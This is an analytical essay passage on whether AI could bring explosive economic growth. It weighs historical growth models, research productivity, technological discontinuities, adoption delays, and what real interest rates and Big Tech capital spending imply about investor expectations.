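Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, made a forecast from this pattern that has now come due. They argued that people, unlike most animals, can cooperate against nature, so that a larger population may grow faster. They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958:

population = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − year)^0.99

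The curve differed from the estimates by only about 7% on average. On this curve, population reaches infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, and each doubling takes roughly half of the time left before that date. In the following table, the actual figures come from Kremer up to 1990 and from the United Nations after that.

| Year | Formula, billions | Actual, billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
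| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |
| Start of 2026 | 205 | 8.3 |

The forecast is wrong even allowing for the date's margin of error of 5.5 years. With a date 5.5 years later, the otherwise unchanged formula would give a population of more than 30 billion by now.

The growth rate of world population peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since fallen by half. But Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994. Anyone who compared only the number of people with the formula would have missed this slowdown for about 25 years. The same could happen with an AI capability index, so analysts should check growth rates as well as levels.

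The pattern broke because people had fewer children as they became richer. The average number of births per woman fell from about 5 in the early 1950s to 2.5 in the late 2010s. Von Foerster and colleagues had thought that lowering birth rates would take deliberate control, such as heavy taxes on families with more than two children. Some governments did restrict births, most notably China's, but fertility also fell in most countries that did not.

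In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson argues that growth accelerated for most of the last 10,000 years because extra output led to more workers, who produced more ideas. When extra output stopped leading to more workers, capital and technology alone were not enough to keep growth accelerating. Erdil and Besiroglu add that the same theory accounts for both the long acceleration and its end in the 20th century. If AI systems could do the work of people, extra output could again lead to more workers.

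The failed forecast shows that a curve can fit 2,000 years of data and then become wrong within decades because one part of the feedback loop stops working. It doesn't show that the feedback never existed or that nothing could restore it.

### Hanson's separate eras

Growth may instead have jumped a few times from one steady rate to another. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) fitted such a model to two million years of estimated world output. The figures below come from its May 2000 revision.

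| Era | Time for output to double | When it began to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Hanson's model of several growth eras had an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbolic curve, which reached infinity in 2004. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the hyperbolic curve, because a model with several eras has more parameters to adjust.

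Each era in the table grew roughly 150 to 250 times as fast as the one before. If the next transition brings a similar speedup, the economy will double every one to two weeks. In *Testing My Growth Model*, a later post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson gives a looser forecast that within a century or so the economy should switch to doubling every month or faster, and that the switch should take less than five years.

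Hanson tested the approach using only data up to 1900. A version with four eras predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the 20th century, close to the actual 37-fold, though his preferred version predicted only 22-fold.

The model is much worse at predicting dates. Hanson assumed that each era ends after the economy has grown by a similar factor and got 1976, 1996 or 2072 for the next transition, depending on which earlier era he used. The first two dates had already passed when he wrote. Because the model treats the change from farming to industry as gradual, it also implies world growth of almost 6% a year around 2020, about twice the actual rate.

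A bigger problem is that the forecast for the next era rests on three earlier transitions, including the change from the growth of animal brains to the growth of human populations. Three are too few to say how large the next transition would be, or whether there will be one.

### Roodman's random-growth model

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, returned to smooth acceleration but added chance. In simplified form, his model is:

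growth rate = s × (output)^B + δ + random shocks

Here s reflects how much the economy reinvests and how productively, and δ allows for depreciation. Growth is exponential if B is zero, but if B is above zero it accelerates and can reach infinity. The shocks accumulate, so a plague or an early invention can shift later history by centuries.

Roodman illustrates the acceleration with an economy whose output is its technology multiplied by its other inputs, such as workers and machines. Both start at 1, so output is 1. After one generation both have doubled, so output is 4. The economy now has four times as much to reinvest, so technology and other inputs each grow by 4 instead of 1, from 2 to 6, and output reaches 36. He argues that economists usually get steady growth only by assuming that technology or population grows at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model.

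When the model is fitted to data since 10,000 BC, B is 0.55, so each doubling of world output raises its growth rate by almost half. The median date for infinite output is 2047. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a plain-language account of the work, gives a 95% range of 16 years either way. If output followed a smooth path to 2047, growth would pass 20% a year around 2037.

Other choices of data give other dates:

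| Data used | Median date of infinity |
|---|---|
| Output since 1 million BC, with one figure per decade after 1950 | 2041 |
| Output since 10,000 BC, with one figure per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 2047 |
| Output since 1 million BC, with yearly figures after 1950 | 2060 |
| Population since 10,000 BC | 2175 |
| Preferred data, but ending in 2000 | 2031 |

The last row casts the most doubt on the forecast. Adding 19 years of data made the predicted date of the explosion 16 years later, a delay almost as long as the time that had passed.

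Roodman himself ran a stricter test, fitting the model only to data before a given date and checking where the next observation fell among the simulated futures. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and the observations for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th. All four observations since 1990 were unusually low. If the model were right, high and low results would be mixed at random. The model therefore failed to predict both the speed of the industrial revolution and the recent slowdown.

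The gap has probably widened since. On the smooth path to 2047, growth would have been between 6% and 7% in 2019 and would be about 9% now, but the world economy is growing by about 3% a year.

Roodman takes the result as a sign that growth is less stable than the last two centuries suggest and could collapse as well as explode, not as a forecast of infinite output. When he added natural resources that the economy uses up, output in his simulation shot up and then fell to almost nothing. His model is a good reason not to assume that growth will stay at 2–3%, but its dates are unreliable given its record since 1960.

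### Whether the early data can settle the question

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, argues that nobody knows enough about early growth to choose between these models. Growth clearly accelerated in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but a single transition explains this at least as well as a trend that began with farming. When he fitted a curve to population since 10,000 BC, adding one observation at a time, the evidence that growth rose with population became statistically significant only once the data reached about 1750.

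The early figures are very poor. Garfinkel traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to one speculative paragraph in a much older book. Different data sets agree partly because they draw on one another. Angus Maddison, whose figures economists use widely, relied heavily on Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 atlas for the years before 1500, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023). Kremer and Roodman use the same atlas.

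Hanson relied on an estimate that about half a million people were alive between 1 million and 500,000 BC. But Roodman noticed that the source multiplies 0.28 people per square kilometre by 34.5 million square kilometres, which gives 9.7 million.

Errors in population estimates can reverse the conclusion that growth accelerated. The usual estimates are 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. On these figures, population doubled about every 1,850 years before AD 1 and every 1,130 years afterwards, so growth accelerated. If the true figure for AD 1 was 255 million, which is 50% higher, the doubling times are about 1,670 and 2,040 years, and growth slowed.

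Paul Christiano accepted that the data for AD 1 to 1500 are probably too noisy to use, but argued that discarding them removes evidence against smooth acceleration as well as evidence for it. The remaining reliable data, from 1500 on, show growth rising over several centuries and not in one jump. He also thought smooth acceleration was the simpler theory, because a model with three eras needs more assumptions. Another commenter found jumps more plausible because historians can name specific causes for them, while the causes of smooth growth seem vague.

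In the discussion of Garfinkel's post, Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether the growth rate rises in strict proportion to size (B = 1), even though any B above zero eventually produces an explosion. Garfinkel agreed that whether B is above zero was the more important question. Roodman accepted that growth may accelerate in episodes, and that those episodes may all be in the past.

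Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* points out that even if history consists of separate eras, a further era could bring another acceleration. This is a much weaker argument than an established trend would be. Two or three jumps show only that accelerations have happened, while a trend would also indicate roughly when to expect the next one.

I would put most weight on Garfinkel's criticism for the period before 1500 and on Christiano's reply for the period after it.

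### Falling research productivity

Records of technology are better than records of ancient population. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb used records of technology to measure research productivity, the rate of improvement that a given amount of research effort produces.

Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. The pace held steady for decades, but sustaining it took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. For the US economy as a whole, they found that research productivity, the growth produced by a given amount of research effort, halves about every 13 years.

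These results count against the idea that a fixed number of researchers produces steady progress, but not against an intelligence explosion. An explosion depends on whether the return to research, meaning the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of research effort, exceeds 1. Between 1971 and 2014, chip density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled just over four times, a return of about 5. The return was therefore far above 1 even though ideas for better chips became much harder to find. For the whole US economy, the return was about a third.

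Finding out which figure applies to AI software requires evidence beyond chips and national totals. The chip figure also leaves out the cost of building factories, which AI researchers could not avoid by thinking faster.

### Sudden jumps in technology

An intelligence explosion might also begin with one large step. AI Impacts looked for such steps in 37 technological trends (*Discontinuous progress in history: an update*, 2020). It measured each advance by how many years the earlier trend would have taken to get as far. For example, if a record had been rising by 2 units a year and one invention raised it by 30, that was a jump of about 15 years. AI Impacts counted a jump of at least ten years as a discontinuity, and one of at least a hundred years as a large discontinuity.

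It found ten large jumps with robust evidence. They include the steamship *Great Eastern* in 1858, which was far bigger than any earlier ship, the first transatlantic telegraph cables, and a 1987 material that superconducted at much higher temperatures than earlier ones. The first nuclear weapons increased the energy released per kilogram of explosive by as much as around 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate would have.

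Technology sometimes leaps ahead, so history does not rule out a sudden advance in AI. The count is a weaker guide to how often this happens, since AI Impacts chose some of the trends because people suspected a jump in them. A jump on one measure may also matter little on others. The *Great Eastern* lost money as a passenger ship, and AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar when nuclear weapons arrived.

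None of the ten produced a visible break in world economic growth. And each was a single step, not a series of accelerating ones.

### How long earlier technologies took to raise productivity

Even major inventions have taken decades to affect national productivity. The following dates show when three of them had a large effect in the country that led their adoption.

| Technology | Starting point | Large effect on productivity | Delay |
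|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | James Watt's patent, 1769 | Britain, 1850–1870 | 80 to 100 years |
| Electricity | First public power stations, 1882 | United States, 1920s | About 40 years |
| Computers | First commercial microprocessor, 1971 | United States, 1995–2004 | About 25 years |

The economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated in 2004 that steam added no more than 0.02 percentage points to Britain's annual productivity growth before 1830, and about 0.4 points at its peak. Early engines burned too much coal to be worth using in most places.

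Another reason factories were slow to benefit from electricity was that they had been laid out for steam power, as Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). One large steam engine drove every machine through shafts and belts, and owners who simply replaced it with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the work, which often meant waiting until the old factory wore out.

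The delays in the table get shorter, but this trend depends on the starting points. Counting from Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 adds more than 50 years to the first delay, and counting from the first commercial computers of the early 1950s makes the third delay about as long as electricity's.

People have taken up AI faster than they took up computers. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) that almost 40% of American adults under 65 were using generative AI in August 2024, less than two years after the release of ChatGPT. Personal computers had reached about 20% three years after IBM's first model. Firms were slower to adopt AI, and in the autumn of 2025 only about one in ten told the US Census Bureau that they used it to produce goods or services. Both AI figures are now old for a technology that changes so fast, and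 they count any use at all, so they are weak evidence of how far firms have reorganized around AI.

ChatGPT is four years old. At that age, electricity was lighting a few city districts, so the lack of a clear effect of AI in national productivity figures is no evidence that the effect will be small. If AI took as long as computers did after the microprocessor, about 25 years, the effect would appear around 2047, or around 2037 counting from 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests.

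These delays are evidence against explosive growth within the next few years if AI remains a tool that firms have to reorganize around. They are weaker evidence about AI that could do the reorganizing itself, because no earlier technology could. The small size of past effects is harder to discount. Computers raised US productivity growth by at most about 1.5 percentage points a year, and steam added less than half a point in Britain. To lift world growth from 3% to 20%, AI would have to add 17 points, more than ten times the most that computers added.

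## What interest rates and investment say about expected growth

Bond prices and company budgets partly reflect expectations about the future, whereas growth statistics and historical trends describe the past. People who lend for 30 years or build data centres have money at stake in how the economy develops. They can be wrong, so their choices can only test whether investors expect explosive growth, not whether it will happen.

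### Why faster growth should raise interest rates

The real interest rate is what lenders earn after inflation. Lenders give up some consumption now for more later, and an extra $1,000 matters less to someone who will be much richer by then. People who expect to be much richer soon therefore want to save less and borrow more, which pushes real interest rates up.

Economists usually assume that the value of an extra dollar is proportional to 1/C^θ, where C is a person's consumption and θ is the strength of their wish to even out consumption over time. Someone who lends a dollar this year gives up 1/C₀^θ. Next year they get back 1 + r dollars worth 1/C₁^θ each, which they discount by a factor of 1 + ρ because they are impatient. Lending is just worthwhile when

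1 + r = (1 + ρ) × (C₁ ÷ C₀)^θ

For small rates this is approximately r = ρ + θ × g, where g is expected consumption growth. If ρ is 1% and θ is 1, expected growth of 2% implies a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 20% implies 21%. Estimates of θ vary widely, and at 20% growth the full formula gives a rate of about 11% if θ is 0.5 and 45% if θ is 2.

A higher risk of death also raises interest rates, because people have less reason to save for a future they may not live to see. In the first example, a 5% yearly chance of human extinction would raise the rate from 3% to about 8.4%. High rates alone therefore can't show whether investors expect rapid growth or a high risk of death.

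### The case from low rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this reasoning in a forum post to argue that investors did not expect transformative AI soon. Real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, so either such AI was probably decades away or markets were badly wrong.

Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and interest rates in a later paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). Most earlier studies had estimated real rates by subtracting a guess at expected inflation from ordinary bond yields. Chow and colleagues mainly used inflation-protected bonds, whose payments rise with prices, and compared their yields with professional forecasts of growth over the next ten years. When expected growth rose by one percentage point, real rates typically rose by about half a point. At that ratio, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 20% would add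 more than nine points to real rates.

But the data contain nothing close to such a rise, and changes in growth forecasts explained at most 10% of the variation in changes in real rates. Chow and colleagues reply that a shock as large as transformative AI should outweigh the other influences on real rates. They calculated that the US ten-year real rate of 1.6% at the end of 2022 implied average growth of 2.6% over the following decade, but warned against taking this calculation too seriously.

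They prefer bonds to shares as evidence because faster growth could raise or lower share prices. It raises future profits, but it also raises the interest rate at which investors discount them. The winning company might also not be listed on a stock exchange.

### A small chance of an explosion barely moves yields

The argument is strong against the view that investors are confident of an explosion, but much weaker against the view that they think one is possible. Suppose growth will be 2% for five years, after which there is some chance that it jumps to 20% and stays there. With ρ at 1% and θ at 1, the formula gives these yields:

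| Chance of the jump | Ten-year real yield | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.6% | 3.4% |
| 25% | 4.6% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 6.4% | 5.4% |
| 100% | 11.7% | 18.0% |

If the jump happens, people will be so rich that they hardly care about the bond's repayment. A 10% chance of the jump can therefore lower the bond's price by at most 10%, which raises the annual yield on a 30-year bond by only about 0.35 percentage points. Yields often move by more than this in ordinary trading.

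Uncertainty about growth can also push interest rates down, because people save more when they fear a bad outcome. And if AI keeps inventing goods that people badly want, an extra dollar may stay valuable even to the rich, so rates may not rise. Chow and colleagues acknowledge both exceptions.

### Why real yields have risen

Real yields are much higher now than when Chow and colleagues wrote. The US ten-year real yield was 2.06% in July 2025 and 2.36% in July 2026, compared with a long-term average of 0.99% (YCharts' *10 Year Real Treasury Rate*, 2026). By 2 December 2026 it had reached 2.91% (EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026), half a point higher than in July, when the Stanford tracker scored interest rates as mild evidence of transformation.

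The present yield is almost exactly what the formula gives for ordinary growth of 2%, but that means little, because yields were well below 3% for years while growth was about the same. The change in the yield is more informative. New expectations about AI almost certainly did not cause the whole rise since July 2025, but if they did, the chance of an explosion would be about one in seven under the model behind the table.

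Public debt is a rival explanation for rising interest rates. The economist Robin Brooks argues in *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?* (2026) that US saving and investment data point "overwhelmingly" to the budget deficit. A government that borrows more has to offer lenders a better return, especially if they start to doubt its finances.

Others attribute higher real borrowing costs to AI companies, which compete with governments for the same savings when they borrow to build data centres. Robertson (2026) reported in *Analysis-AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* that in August, real borrowing costs across major economies reached their highest level in more than a decade as both groups sold more bonds. This explanation is compatible with higher growth expectations, since companies borrow because they expect AI to be profitable. But they may expect large profits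 without expecting the economy to grow much faster.

Brooks tested the second explanation in early November, when AI shares fell sharply. If AI investment had been holding yields up, yields should have fallen too, but *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (2026) reports essentially no effect. This result also counts against growth expectations as a cause, but it covers only one week, which included the US midterm elections. The ten-year real yield then rose from 2.63% on 6 November to 2.91% a week later. Brooks attributes November's rise to the Federal Reserve, which took a tougher line on interest rates than investors had expected (*Lessons from 2026*).

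### Yields fell when AI companies released new models

Researchers can partly separate AI from these other influences by studying how yields move around AI news. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, updated July 2026) examines US government bond yields around 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks. They should have risen if good news about AI made investors expect much faster growth.

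To check whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, each with as many dates per year as there were real releases. When they counted 15 trading days on either side of each date, the random dates rarely produced falls as large as those around the real releases (p = 0.04, after a correction for testing many bonds). With 30 days on either side, the result was not significant (p = 0.13).

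They also sorted the releases by whether Metaculus forecasters then moved their expected date for general AI earlier or later. The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases where the date moved earlier. This makes AI news a more likely cause, but it makes the direction of the change harder to explain.

In the simplest model, lower yields mean that investors expect slower growth or see less risk of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release lowered expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points. Over 30 releases, that would be a drop of about 1.5 points, which is most of normal growth. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, noticed a similar problem in an earlier version of the study, whose estimates implied that the releases of 2023–24 had together lowered long-term yields by 1.5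 points. Effects that large suggest that the estimates are too high or that the simplest model is wrong.

AI could also make US government debt safer. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* estimates that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would raise the value of that debt by $1.3 trillion, because a richer country collects more tax. If investors fully priced this in, ordinary Treasury yields would fall by about 0.7 percentage points. So modest optimism about AI could lower yields, even though expectations of an explosion should raise them.

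### When the gains go to a few people

The interest-rate rule treats the economy as one person, which fails if AI enriches a minority. Suppose the owners of AI companies account for 40% of all consumption and expect their own consumption to grow by 30% a year, while everyone else expects theirs to fall by 2% a year. Total consumption would grow by almost 11%. The owners would be willing to borrow at 30%, but if nobody will lend to them against future profits, everyone else will buy safe bonds even at a yield of about −1%.

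Caleb Maresca modelled this case in a paper that Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes. In this model, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero, and the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to more than 20%. But in Maresca's earlier *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households compete for wealth before the technology arrives, and one-year rates rise to between 10% and 16%. Since two reasonable sets of assumptions can produce opposite results, low rates are weaker evidence against explosive growth than Chow and colleagues' argument suggests.

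### What five companies' spending implies

In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (June 2026), Jessica and Jonathan Wachter infer expectations from investment instead. They start from the capital spending of five technology companies and ask how productive AI would have to be for that spending to break even. In the following table, the October plans come from Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*, and all other figures are the Wachters'. Spending is in billions of dollars.

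| Company | 2022 | 2025 | 2026, as of June | 2026, as of October | Productivity gain its spending implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 132 | 200 | about 220 | 2.0-fold |
| Alphabet | 31 | 91 | 180 | up to 205 | 3.1-fold |
| Microsoft | 24 | 65 | 175 | about 170 | 3.6-fold |
| Meta | 31 | 72 | 135 | up to 145 | 2.5-fold |
| Oracle | 5 | 21 | 65 | – | 6.1-fold |
| Total | 155 | 381 | 755 | – | 2.7-fold |

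In their model, the amount of capital a company wants is proportional to its productivity. They assume that AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year and that the five companies' $155 billion of spending in 2022 only replaced what wore out. The companies therefore owned $620 billion of capital (155 ÷ 0.25) at the time. They are on course to spend $2,452 billion from 2024 to 2027. If productivity jumped once at the start, that sum would have to pay for both the new capital and four years of wear, which implies a 2.7-fold jump in the AI sector's productivity.

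The higher October plans hardly change the result. But 44% of the total is the Wachters' own estimate for 2027, and no company had given formal guidance for that year. If spending in 2027 only matched the updated 2026 level, the jump would be about 2.5-fold.

The Wachters then add the possibility of further jumps of the same size. They assume a 50% chance of one in 2029 and again in 2030, which gives three scenarios:

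| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | Extra output by 2030 | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| "Singularity" | 2 | 25% | 58% | 39% |

Even the last scenario is far from explosive growth. The Wachters put AI's contribution in it at 8.3% a year by dividing 58% by seven years, but with compounding it is 6.8%, about a third of Nordhaus's threshold. They also assumed the 50%, choosing it as the figure that expresses the greatest uncertainty, so the spending data support only the first jump.

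For the years after 2030, the Wachters use share prices. US shares pay dividends of about 1% of their price, and the Wachters assume that investors want a real return of about 8%, so dividends must grow by about 7% a year. If all that growth comes from AI jumps that each add 169%, the probability of a jump must be about 4% a year. But companies also pay shareholders by buying back shares. If buybacks returned another 2% a year, total payouts would only have to grow by 5% a year, and the probability would be 3%.

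The model also shows how investors could expect faster growth without much change in interest rates. In its most extreme case, in which AI makes up the whole economy, expected annual consumption growth is almost four percentage points higher, but the safe interest rate is only about half a point higher because the extra growth comes in rare, unpredictable jumps.

### Why companies and markets might be wrong

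Companies may invest to avoid losing profit to rivals. Suppose a search company spends $100 billion on AI that brings in $60 billion of new profit and protects $50 billion of existing profit from a rival. The investment is profitable for the company, but the economy gains only $60 billion. Several companies may also build for the same customers. The Wachters reply that each company's spending implies a large jump even if it expects to be the only survivor. This shows that each company's plan could make sense alone, but leaves open whether all five can succeed together.

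The spending could also be a bubble, like the fibre-optic boom of the late 1990s. By late October 2026 the five companies had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, and the AI boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. These commitments show that managers are serious, but they also make stopping costly if demand is lower than expected.

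Bond investors could err in the other direction, because they have never seen a large economy grow 20% a year. Traders who notice a wrong price usually correct it by betting against it. But someone who expects explosive growth in 15 years might have to wait most of that time for other investors to agree, and someone who expects extinction would not expect to be able to spend the winnings.

### What would count for or against explosive growth

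The clearest sign that investors expected explosive growth would be a rise of several percentage points in long-term real yields across many countries, including those with little public debt. Yields should also rise on good news about AI. Fear of extinction would raise yields too, but it would discourage companies from building things that take decades to pay off. High yields alongside growing investment, increasingly funded by sales to customers, would therefore suggest that investors expect growth rather than extinction.

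If real yields fell back towards 1% and companies cut their spending because customers would not pay for more AI, that would count strongly against the claim that investors expect an explosion. Low yields alone would not, because in cases like Maresca's model, yields can be low even when investors expect an explosion. But that model also predicts that investors will demand very high returns on shares, so low yields combined with ordinary expected returns on shares would also count against the claim.
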